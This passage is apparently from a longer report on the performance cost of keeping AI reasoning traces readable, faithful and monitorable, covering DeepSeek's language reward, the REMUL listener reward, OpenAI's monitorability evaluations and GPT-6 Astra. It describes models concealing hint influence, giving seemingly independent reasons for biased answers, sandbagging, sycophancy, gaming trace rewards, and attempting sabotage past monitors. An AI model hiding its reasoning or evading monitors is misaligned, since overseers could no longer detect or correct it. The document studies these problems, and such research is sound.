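Factored decomposition made a model rely more on its written reasoning by changing how it worked through a question. Developers can also train a model to reason more readably or faithfully by scoring its reasoning trace and adding that score to the reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this in January 2025 to keep each trace in one language so people could read it. In February 2026, researchers at two American universities and Cisco rewarded traces that other models could follow, hoping to make them more faithful.

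### DeepSeek's language reward

DeepSeek's model R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. The training rewarded correct final answers and putting the reasoning and answer in separately marked sections. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this training raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

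*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question of how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that such a number must be a multiple of 60. It then notes in Chinese that the next multiple, 120, is over 100, and concludes in English that there is only one. The reasoning is correct, but a reader who doesn't know Chinese can't check the middle step.

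For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a *language-consistency reward*:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

A trace of 200 words with 180 in the target language gets 0.9. DeepSeek added this number to the rest of the reward. If a right answer earns 1 (an illustrative value), a right answer with half its trace in the wrong language gets 1.5 in total. A wrong answer with a trace entirely in the target language gets 1, so the right answer still scores higher.

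The language reward matters most when a model's attempts are equally good. DeepSeek's algorithm samples 16 responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 are correct, correctness gives none of them an advantage, so the choice of language can determine which ones the algorithm reinforces.

To measure how the language reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. The model is *distilled*, meaning it is a small model that learned from a larger one's outputs. Its traces stayed consistent in language throughout training with the reward, but gradually became less consistent without it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek kept it in R1 anyway, on the grounds that people prefer readable output.

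The baseline is good because the same model had the same training apart from the reward. But DeepSeek published the scores only as curves and described the loss in words, so the size of this legibility tax is uncertain. R1 is also nearly a hundred times larger than the model in the experiment. We can't work out R1's legibility tax by comparing R1 with R1-Zero, because R1 went through several other stages of training.

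In addition to the language reward, DeepSeek trained R1 with a safety reward that covered both the reasoning trace and the final summary. It judged helpfulness from the summary alone to avoid interfering with the reasoning.

It is also unclear how well the reward worked outside DeepSeek's own tests. Wang and colleagues still found mixed languages in R1's traces. Across the models they tested, mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found that R1 switched languages on 27.1% of Chinese mathematics problems, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero, which was trained without the reward. They suspect this surprising result comes from their sampling method, which always took the most probable next token.

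### What forcing one language does to accuracy

The closest follow-up to DeepSeek's experiment is *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025). The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems in Ukrainian. When they rewarded only correctness, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, but the share of Ukrainian words in the traces fell from 82.9% to 0.3% as the model switched almost entirely to English. The model had tried some English solutions during training, and training reinforced them because they were correct more often.

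When the researchers added a language reward modelled on DeepSeek's, the traces stayed in Ukrainian but accuracy improved noticeably less. They too show this only as a curve. They call the loss modest in one place but say elsewhere that such remedies remove much of the gain. In Korean, the reward lowered a different small model's score on a general-knowledge test by only 0.5 points, but it raised the share of Korean words only from 71.6% to 75.2%.

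The same researchers could also keep the Llama model mostly in Ukrainian by narrowing the range of responses it tried in training. That lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points on the school problems and by 10 to 12 on harder ones. Part of these larger losses may come from the narrower range rather than from using Ukrainian, since a model that tries fewer responses may find fewer good solutions.

Li and colleagues enforced a single language after training by preventing the model from choosing tokens in any other. Their model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to 500 mathematics problems in Chinese. Restricting it to Chinese lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Switching to English has an obvious use for a word like "undefined", which is one token and has a clear mathematical meaning, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens and are more ambiguous.

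On fill-in questions from China's college entrance examination, however, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. It seems to switch to English by habit, which helps on average but hurts on material it learned mostly in Chinese. Li and colleagues then trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help, and guiding the model with it raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

Wang and colleagues controlled which script models used in their reasoning traces on logic puzzles in six languages. For English, French and Chinese, making a model reason in the question's script made little difference. For Hindi, forcing the reasoning into the Latin alphabet improved accuracy by 44% to 115%, depending on the model, and Hindi's own script gave the worst results. Arabic and Japanese showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier study of logic puzzles in which single-language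 responses were more accurate than mixed-language ones. Difficulty could explain this, because models mix languages more on harder problems and also get more of those wrong.

*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) likewise reports a significant performance loss from enforcing one language on models trained by reinforcement learning. However, all these results may exaggerate the loss, because the restrictions were imposed only when the model was used, so it had no chance to adapt to them. DeepSeek, whose comparison is fairer in this respect, found the smallest loss.

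Models told to reason in one language can also switch to another on harder problems, where readers most need to follow the reasoning. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models to reason in the language of the question and tested them at four levels of difficulty. The distilled 7B model from DeepSeek's experiment wrote 97.9% of its traces in Bengali on the easiest Bengali problems, but only 1.6% one level up. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, even though the problems were harder. In Swahili, it rose from 4.5% to 35.7%. Presumably, switching to a language the model handles better more than made up for the extra difficulty.

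How much is lost when a model reasons in a single language depends heavily on the language, and also on who is reading. A Ukrainian pupil loses something when the model reasons in English, but an overseer who reads English may find the trace easier to check than before. For that overseer, training for correctness alone improved both accuracy and readability, so there was no legibility tax.

### Rewarding traces that other models can follow

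A trace can be entirely in English and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to reward faithfulness more directly. Their method, REMUL, is based on the hypothesis that a trace is more likely to be faithful if someone else can continue from it and reach the same answer.

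The model in training, called the speaker, writes a reasoning trace and an answer. The team cuts the trace off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three other models, called the listeners, receive the question and continue the reasoning from each shortened trace to their own answer, without seeing the speaker's. The speaker gets one point each time a listener's answer matches its own, so the reward runs from 0 to 9.

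In the question about the age of Shawna's father, the first part of the trace might say that Aliya is 3 and Shawna is three times as old, so 9. A listener can then easily multiply by 5 to get 45. If the trace begins with unexplained notation, the listeners may reach different answers. They could solve a problem this easy without any help, so the reward is more informative for the speaker on questions where the listeners would otherwise disagree.

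The reward requires the listeners' answers to match the speaker's, whether or not the speaker's answer is right. Clear reasoning that leads to a wrong answer can therefore earn all 9 points, and training on this reward alone lowered accuracy.

Sivakumaran and colleagues first tried to fix this by adding 3 points for a correct answer, but average accuracy fell below its level before training. They conclude that the two signals conflict. Judging by the published formula, the weighting may also have contributed to the drop. A wrong answer that every listener reaches earns 9 points, while a right answer that listeners reach five times out of nine earns 5 + 3 = 8.

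REMUL instead trains for the two goals separately. It first trains the whole model by reinforcement learning on the listener reward. It then trains a small set of additional parameters on correct answers, ignoring the words of the trace, and merges them into the model. This second step teaches the model to end with the right answer without training it to reason in a particular way.

### What REMUL gained and lost

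The team trained two models with about 14 billion parameters each, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 questions and tested them on four other sets of reasoning problems. The table shows the published results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over those four sets.

| Version | Accuracy | Admits the hint | Early-answer score | Inserted-mistake score | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.429 | 0.697 | 93.2 |
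| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.389 | 0.680 | 91.1 |
| Faithfulness only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.483 | 0.739 | 94.7 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.428 | 0.697 | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.462 | 0.728 | 94.1 |

The hint is a user's remark suggesting an answer. The hint column gives the percentage of cases in which the model cited the remark as its reason, counting only cases where the remark changed its answer. The next two columns resemble the truncation and corruption tests that Radhakrishnan and colleagues used on decomposition, and higher scores in them are meant to show that the answer depends more on the trace. For the last column, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rated how easy the traces were to read.

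The paper presents REMUL as improving both faithfulness and accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with the correctness-only baseline, REMUL lost 1.0 percentage point of accuracy on Qwen3-14B and about 1.5 on Phi-4. Correctness-only training had added only about 3 points, so REMUL kept roughly two thirds of that gain on Qwen3-14B and half on Phi-4. OpenAI's checkable model lost 20 points but also kept about half of its gain.

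These fractions are rough. One of the four sets has 120 questions, so a single question moves its score by 0.8 points. On the largest set, which has 3,259 logic puzzles, Qwen3-14B scored 38.3% after correctness-only training and 35.7% with REMUL.

The comparison also lacks a model trained on final answers without the listener reward, so we can't tell how much of REMUL's accuracy comes from the training on final answers, or whether the listener reward lowered accuracy more than the totals show. Training on final answers might also have weakened the link between trace and answer, because it can teach a model to give the right answer after a trace that points to a different one. All of REMUL's faithfulness scores in the table are a little lower than those for the listener reward alone, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

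REMUL needs no listeners after training, so in Leike's terms most of its overhead is a development tax. The choice of training questions also affected the results. When the team trained on questions from one of the four test collections, accuracy on that collection rose from 77.3% to 83.0%, but the model's output mentioned its use of the hint less often than before any training.

### How many listeners, and how different

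Sivakumaran and colleagues varied the listeners and tested the results on two of the four sets. These are the averages:

| Listeners | Accuracy | Admits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.0% | 62.0% |
| Three different models | 34.5% | 64.7% |
| Three copies of the speaker | 34.5% | 62.7% |
| One model, drawn at random | 30.6% | 62.3% |

Copies of the speaker preserved accuracy but lost most of the improvement in faithfulness. A likely reason is that copies share the speaker's tendencies, so they can continue from hints and shortcuts that another model would have trouble following. Similarly, when Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover's solutions became hard to read.

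Using a single listener gave even worse results, possibly because a speaker can adapt to one listener's quirks. But a score based on three continuations is also much noisier than one based on nine, and that noise alone could have harmed training.

All the listeners were about as large as the speaker, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to write for models of similar size, whereas scalable oversight needs it to write for a weaker reader. The experiment also didn't test the traces on human readers.

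### Whether weaker readers can use a stronger model's trace

Roytburg and colleagues used small models as readers and found that traces from more accurate models tended to help them less, but the evidence is thin. The correlation of −0.39 has a narrow margin of error (−0.42 to −0.36), probably because there were many traces, though they came from only 12 models. The correlation between the models' overall ranks for accuracy and helpfulness is only about −0.17, and a different dozen models might show no relationship.

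DeepSeek-R1 is one of the exceptions. It was among the four most accurate models, and its traces ranked third for helpfulness. The traces of a distilled version of R1 ranked tenth, so the language reward may not explain R1's higher ranking.

Length explains part of the pattern. Longer traces helped the small models more (correlation 0.68), even though they contained more repetition and changes of direction. GPT-OSS-120B had the least repetitive traces, and they were among the least helpful. A trace can be brief and tidy because the model has left out steps that only a weaker reader needs.

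Oversight also requires a reader to notice mistakes, so Roytburg and colleagues had small models, as monitors, judge whether traces were correct. They had a larger model insert a wrong answer into some traces and carry it through to the end, and they also collected real mistakes. They scored the monitors from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines how many errors a monitor catches with how many of its alarms are right.

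In mathematics, the monitors did better with models whose traces had been more helpful. For Kimi K2 Thinking, whose traces ranked first, they scored 0.934 on inserted mistakes and 0.804 on real ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, they scored 0.832 and 0.470. They did better on real mistakes with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller and less accurate model, scoring 0.630.

The advantage was narrower on logic questions from law-school admission tests, where one small monitor raised fewer false alarms on the more helpful traces but didn't catch more errors. The team found no benefit on graduate-level science questions after controlling for length. A small monitor that lacks the relevant chemistry knowledge can't check a chemical claim, however well the trace explains the steps.

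Developers mostly train models to be accurate. Roytburg and colleagues ask whether training for both accuracy and usefulness to weaker readers would reduce the conflict between them.

### Traces that only look clear

If developers reward a trace for some sign of clarity or honesty, the model may learn to produce the sign without the clarity or honesty. DeepSeek's formula is easy to game. When the target language is English, a trace with 20 Chinese words out of 100 scores 0.8. Adding 100 words of English filler raises the score to 0.9 but makes the Chinese part no easier to read. A page of English gibberish would score 1. DeepSeek measured language consistency and benchmark scores, which would not show whether a trace had become more informative.

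Sivakumaran and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for this worry. As a comparison, they trained a version of Qwen3-14B directly to admit when a hint had influenced it. It did so 78.4% of the time, far more than any other version. But its early-answer score fell from 0.429 to 0.389 and its inserted-mistake score from 0.697 to 0.672, so its answers seemed to depend less on its traces than before. Its accuracy also fell by almost 5 points. An overseer who looked only at how often the model admitted the hint would have thought it had become much more faithful.

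The listener reward is harder to game because other models have to be able to use the trace. The speaker could still earn the full reward for a trace that explains nothing by stating its answer in the first line for the listeners to copy. If REMUL had taught the model to do this, cutting its traces short should have made little difference to its answers, and the early-answer score should have fallen. The score rose on three of the four test sets and fell very slightly on the other, so this behavior can't have become common.

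A model may get a higher early-answer score just because it is less accurate, since the team calculates the score from how often the model is right after reading part of its trace. This could inflate the score of the version trained for faithfulness alone. This effect can't explain REMUL's improvement, because REMUL's model was also more accurate than the original.

I would put less weight on the legibility scores because they are a language model's opinion of the traces. REMUL's traces also contained fewer phrases like "Wait" and "Hold on", which the paper counts as an improvement. Traces without these phrases are probably more pleasant to read, but if the model still tries and abandons ideas internally, leaving them out makes the trace a less faithful record. Existing tools for grading traces don't help much either. Roytburg and colleagues tested three reward models, which developers use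 to score outputs in training, and found that their scores were almost unrelated to how much a correct trace helped a weaker reader.

A more serious problem is that a listener can follow a good argument for an answer even if the speaker chose the answer for another reason. Suppose a user hints at "Option A", and the speaker picks it to please the user, then writes a sensible case for it. The listeners would agree on Option A and give the speaker full reward. After REMUL training, when a hint changed the model's answer, the model still failed to mention the hint about 32% of the time, compared with 34% before.

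That test was an easy one, because the hint was harmless and the model had no particular reason to hide it. None of these experiments involved a model with something to conceal, or continued training long enough to see whether a speaker would learn to mislead its listeners. This is why some developers prefer not to reward the trace and to accept however readable it turns out to be.

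## Choosing a slower model whose reasoning is easier to monitor

Even when developers don't reward a model's reasoning trace, their choice of model and how long they let it think affect how much the trace reveals. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that a smaller model that thinks for longer can get about as many answers right as a larger model that thinks briefly, while being easier to monitor. The main drawback is the extra computing power, which OpenAI calls the *monitorability tax*. The term also covers any performance a developer gives up to keep a model easier to monitor.

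### Three kinds of evaluation

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor that reads a model's trace can predict or detect specified behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model, and it doesn't need every step. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace omits part of the model's computation, so it isn't fully faithful, but a monitor that can work out 2 × 2 can still follow it. This is why OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness.

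OpenAI built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments between them, of three kinds:

- *Intervention* evaluations change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to detect whether the change affected the answer.
- *Process* evaluations use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took.
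- *Outcome-property* evaluations concern something that researchers can verify separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it from what the model wrote.

### Scoring a monitor

OpenAI's metric, *g-mean²*, accounts for both missed cases and false alarms by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears. Suppose a model used a hint in 100 responses and ignored it in another 100. A monitor that catches 80 of the first group and clears 90 of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that guesses at random, with even odds, scores about 0.25.

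The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, which makes different tests easier to compare but can make a monitor look more useful than it is when misbehaviour is rare. If only 10 responses in 10,000 involved misbehaviour, the monitor that scored 0.72 would catch 8 of them and raise 999 false alarms.

Intervention evaluations are harder to score because nobody can observe whether a hint caused a particular answer, so OpenAI samples the model 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If the hinted answer appears 21 times with the hint and 6 times without, the hint probably caused about 15 of the 21.

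Some of these differences are due to chance. OpenAI originally kept every question on which the hint seemed to have any positive effect, so it included many questions on which it had no effect. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets along with code for a better method, which uses 60% of the samples to check whether the effect is large enough to count and calculates the score from the other 40%. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses the same metric on other models, also leaves out interventions that rarely change the output.

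The correction removed one worrying result. In a test of *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly), monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model was hardly ever sandbagging by then, so the earlier scores were mostly noise.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a language model rate whether a person could follow a reasoning trace and whether it contained all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Several frontier models received high ratings on difficult benchmarks. Developers can rate any trace this way without first finding cases of misbehaviour. But a clear and complete trace could still leave out the real reason for an answer, and the team recommends separate tests for deliberately evasive models.

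### Swapping size for thinking time

In almost all of OpenAI's tests, monitors did much better when they could read the trace than when they saw only the model's actions and final answers. They also did better when the model thought for longer. Exceptions included one test of *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear), in which monitorability was very low.

A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without showing it in the text. Asked for the age of Shawna's father, a large model might answer 45 immediately, while a small one might first have to write down the intermediate step that Shawna is 9. However, a very small model may be bad at using its reasoning trace, which could also make it harder to monitor.

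To test this, OpenAI built a family of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. It trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It measured capability as the average score on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition for school students) and problems from Codeforces (a competitive programming site).

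OpenAI then compared the monitorability of models with the same capability score. In general, a smaller model run at higher effort could reach a score comparable to that of a large model run at low effort, and was easier to monitor.

The smaller model needs less computing for each token but writes many more of them. The amount of computing grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so the trade might look like this (the numbers are invented for illustration):

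| Option | Parameters | Tokens written | Relative computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 100 billion | 1,000 | 1 |
| Large model, higher effort | 100 billion | 2,000 | 2 |
| Small model, high effort | 20 billion | 10,000 | 2 |

The size of the tax depends on which large-model option is the baseline. Compared with the first option, the small model uses twice as much computing and loses no capability. But a developer with that much computing could also choose the second option, and the large model would probably get more answers right with the extra thinking. Compared with the second option, the small model uses no more computing but is somewhat less capable. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both comparisons.

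It describes the lost capability as small and the gain in monitorability as much larger, but its text gives no figure for either. A graph shows the extra computing, but only for selected examples. The experiment is therefore better evidence that developers can make this trade than of how much capability and computing they would give up.

OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, possibly by chance. The capability tests closely resembled the training tasks, and the trade-off might be worse on unfamiliar work. OpenAI didn't consider how long users would have to wait. A small model writes each token faster, but it may well finish later if it has to write ten times as many, and that delay could matter more to users than the electricity.

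### Paying only when something looks wrong

A developer can also get more text to monitor by questioning the model after it has answered. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, with the original trace still in context. The monitor then read both the original trace and the new one the model wrote in response. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had thought only briefly.

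The monitor got less information when it saw the follow-up answer without the new trace. OpenAI concludes that models disclose less in what they tell the user than in their reasoning. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question. The approach is attractive because a developer could use a fast model for everything and generate the extra reasoning only in suspicious cases, although another method would first have to identify those cases.

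The monitor uses computing power too. Monitors were generally more accurate when they were larger or thought longer, and extra thinking helped more when they could read the trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI doesn't give a figure for this either.

### The cost of leaving traces unrewarded

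Longer traces help a monitor only if they remain informative. Researchers have found that strong optimisation pressure on traces, which means rewarding or penalising what they contain, can make them less informative. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI therefore aims to avoid such pressure.

This restraint also forgoes any improvement the developer might have gained by, for example, rewarding sound intermediate steps or penalising plans to cheat. Guan and colleagues state the policy but don't estimate what OpenAI gives up by following it. To measure the loss, a developer would have to train two models identically, except for also rewarding one for the content of its trace, and compare their performance.

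DeepSeek's test of its language reward came close to this comparison, as did the REMUL experiment, which rewarded traces that other models could follow. In both, the model trained with the trace reward did slightly worse on at least some tasks, so a developer who left the traces alone would have lost no accuracy. But those rewards were for readability and faithfulness. A reward for better reasoning might raise accuracy, and a developer who left the traces alone would miss that gain.

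Developers may also be giving up better monitoring. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a trace for how much information it carries about the model's own output. If four answers seem equally likely before anyone reads the trace, a trace that makes the model's answer certain carries two bits of information, and one that leaves all four equally likely carries none. Computing this reward doesn't require a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one.

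Bakker and Anwar tried rewarding reasoning traces in three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, in one case because the model had been trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not been degraded. These were research models, and a method that repairs known damage might not work on a frontier model. If it does work, a blanket rule against rewarding traces would make oversight worse than it needs to be.

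### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

By December 2025, OpenAI had tracked monitorability through two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early on and then stayed about the same. This gave OpenAI some reason to think monitorability would last, though it warned that much larger runs might reduce it. In March 2026, it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which presents this lack of control as reassuring for safety.

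Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared the two models using the 2025 evaluations and the corrected scoring method. At most trace lengths, monitors that read only the trace did worse with Astra than with Sol, on average across the evaluations.

Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces. More of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When both models ran at medium effort, Astra scored lower in almost every environment. The gap narrowed among longer traces, and in three environments it largely closed.

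In two others it didn't. One involved destructive actions. The other tested whether a patient's opinion influences the model's answers to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the traces contained what looked like independent reasons for them.

Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the influence that OpenAI was testing for. But monitors that saw everything still did worse with Astra at most lengths.

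Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its trace, which could make the trace less trustworthy as evidence. OpenAI tests this control by giving a model a problem along with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

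OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's traces. If that is right, leaving traces unrewarded isn't enough to keep them informative. OpenAI may have given up some performance by not rewarding the traces and still lost monitorability, though it might have lost more if it had rewarded them.

### Why newer models write down less

Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. The system card cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the length of task it can manage this way, measured by the time a skilled person would need, may have grown about tenfold.

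That figure is uncertain because the tests are too easy for Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used questions a model must answer with a single token. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, a level that GPT-5.5 reached on four. To get an estimate at all, the researchers added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them.

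OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) links the change to pretraining. Models with lower *perplexity*, meaning they predict text better, can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects other evidence for this relationship. This is awkward for developers because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. Better pretraining could make written reasoning unnecessary even if nobody rewards a model for hiding its reasoning.

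Changes to a model's design can have a similar effect. Kahn (2026), a journalist at *Fortune*, reports that part of Astra uses *recurrent depth*, in which the model passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token, so it can do more computation without writing more text. OpenAI doubts that this design explains Astra's greater control over its traces, but it found in its November study that some design changes improve reasoning without a trace.

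The same study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning traces. OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia, in its summary of the study, adds that models with more control weren't always better at getting past monitors.

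The trend seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that trace monitoring works less well on this model than on GPT-6 Astra in some tests. thezvi expects trace monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most. That may be too pessimistic about monitors that have access to the model's actions as well as its trace. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to carry out sabotage unnoticed, a sensitive monitor of this kind caught nearly every attempt. Traces matter more when the actions look innocent. For instance, if a model does poor work on safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it was trying.

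### What the extra computing still buys

Paying for longer reasoning still seems worthwhile for a developer using Astra. Most of the lost monitorability was in short reasoning traces, so running Astra at low effort to save money reduces oversight more than running Sol at low effort did.

Longer traces were easier to monitor in 2025 at least partly because the models relied on them to solve problems. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything, a developer can pay for thousands of extra tokens and learn little about how it reached its answer. The two environments where Astra's longer traces remained less informative than Sol's may be early examples of this. In such cases, the same amount of computing would provide less oversight than OpenAI's 2025 results suggest.

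Switching to a smaller or older model partly avoids this problem, since a less capable model has to write down more of its reasoning. But the model also has to be able to do the job. OpenAI's 2025 comparison worked because the smaller models could reach the same scores by thinking for longer. On the hardest tasks people want Astra for, a smaller model may fail however long it thinks. The Astra system card compares Astra and Sol at equal trace lengths and equal effort settings, but not at equal capability, so it doesn't show how much more it would cost to get the same work from Sol.

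The tax is easiest to justify for a small number of high-stakes tasks. Inc. Russia points out that longer reasoning could substantially raise costs and delays for companies that handle millions of requests.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's ability to rely on trace monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until monitoring reaches a milestone such as a successor to trace monitors. To preserve monitorability, developers would then delay more capable models as well as spend more on computing for the models they already have.

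## Measuring the cost against a fair baseline

A developer who runs a small model for longer uses more computing power or gets less capability, depending on which large model it would otherwise have run. The choice of comparison can also turn a loss into a gain. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. OpenAI's checkable model rose from roughly 40% accuracy to 60%, so its tax was minus 20 percentage points by this definition, but plus 20 when measured against the correctness-only baseline.

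These figures serve different purposes. A before-and-after comparison shows whether safety training damaged a model. It suits training that was never meant to add skill, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer choosing how to train a model in mathematics needs a second trained model as the baseline, and the result depends on what the two models have in common.

### What the two models should share

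Training compute is the obvious thing to equalise, but it is hard to count. Checkability training takes several rounds, each with a new verifier, which adds to the total compute. But Kirchner and colleagues reset the prover every round and split its training between two roles, so the final helpful prover had learned from only one round, and only about half of that was practice at answering correctly. It had more training than the baseline if every round is counted, but possibly less if only that practice is counted.

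Inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer a question, also differed. The baseline wrote long solutions that worked through each problem in several ways, which helps catch mistakes, so some of its accuracy may have come from writing more rather than from writing obscurely.

Researchers also need to put equal effort into finding good training settings for both methods. A team may work harder on its own method, which can hide a tax, while a new method with poor settings can look worse than it is. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data, but only for one size of verifier. They used ChatGPT's defaults for most other settings, though they gave every method the same small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

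For a fair comparison, both models should also have the same freedom to reason before they answer, and the team should use the same rule to decide when to stop training each one. The score must not reward exploits. Otherwise, removing an exploit will look like a loss of ability, as it would have in the programming task if Farquhar and colleagues had judged MONA by training reward alone.

The table shows which conditions the main comparisons met. A question mark means it is unclear whether the comparison met the condition, and a dash means the condition doesn't apply because the comparison involved no training.

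| Comparison | Training compute | Inference compute | Tuning | Freedom to reason | Stopping rule | Exploit-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues: checkable or correctness-only model | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kim and Lee: ordinary game or solver alone | No | ? | ? | No | No | Yes |
| Kim and Lee: solver with or without translator | No | No | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
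| Pu and colleagues: proofs in Lean or in ordinary writing | Yes | No | – | ? | – | ? |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues: factored decomposition or ordinary trace | Yes | No | ? | No | – | Yes |
| Farquhar and colleagues: MONA or ordinary training, programming task | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek: with or without language reward | Yes | ? | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues: REMUL or correctness-only model | No | ? | ? | No | ? | Yes |
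| OpenAI: small model at high effort or large model at low effort | No | No | ? | Yes | ? | Yes |

No comparison clearly met every condition. Some of the differences that broke a condition are part of the method being tested, so they belong in the reported cost. Factored decomposition, for instance, works by limiting what a model can see, and a developer who uses a smaller model with more thinking time does so to allocate computing differently.

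The baseline comparisons for MONA and DeepSeek's language reward are fairly good because their teams changed little except the reward. Both teams also published full training curves, so readers can compare the models at any point in training instead of relying on the team's choice of when to stop.

### When to stop the baseline

In the main checkability run, Kirchner and colleagues ended each round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions became as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. They trained the correctness-only baseline for a fixed number of steps. They saw no qualitative difference between checkability rounds that stopped early and rounds that didn't, but this doesn't show whether they stopped the baseline at a fair point.

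Contractors judged the baseline's solutions from step 3,000 and step 7,000. By step 8,000, the baseline's accuracy had dropped sharply because its solutions had grown long enough to hit the length limit. A comparison at that step would have shown a much smaller legibility tax.

The team knew of no principled way to choose an earlier point, but one option is to set a legibility standard in advance and compare the most accurate version of each model that meets it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the standard is that contractors judge 85% of solutions correctly, and the checkable model meets it at 60% accuracy. If an early version of the baseline meets the same standard at 70% accuracy, the developer should skip checkability training and stop ordinary training sooner. If the baseline meets the standard only at accuracies below 50%, checkability training adds more than 10 percentage points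 of accuracy at that standard.

Either outcome would be consistent with a 20-point gap at the end of training. Telling them apart would require human judgments of many versions of the baseline, but the team collected them for only two besides the starting model. Collecting more would be expensive, though a small verifier could first narrow down which versions are worth showing to people.

### The comparison missing from Kim and Lee's experiment

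Kim and Lee concede that their ordinary prover's lack of a reasoning step before its proof could be another main cause of the legibility tax. But the solver they compared it with had no separate scratch space either. It wrote a single text, as the ordinary prover did, and the prompts told both to work step by step. The difference is that the solver could use its text however it liked, while the prover's text also had to please a verifier. A fair test of the reasoning step needs four models, and Kim and Lee trained two of them:

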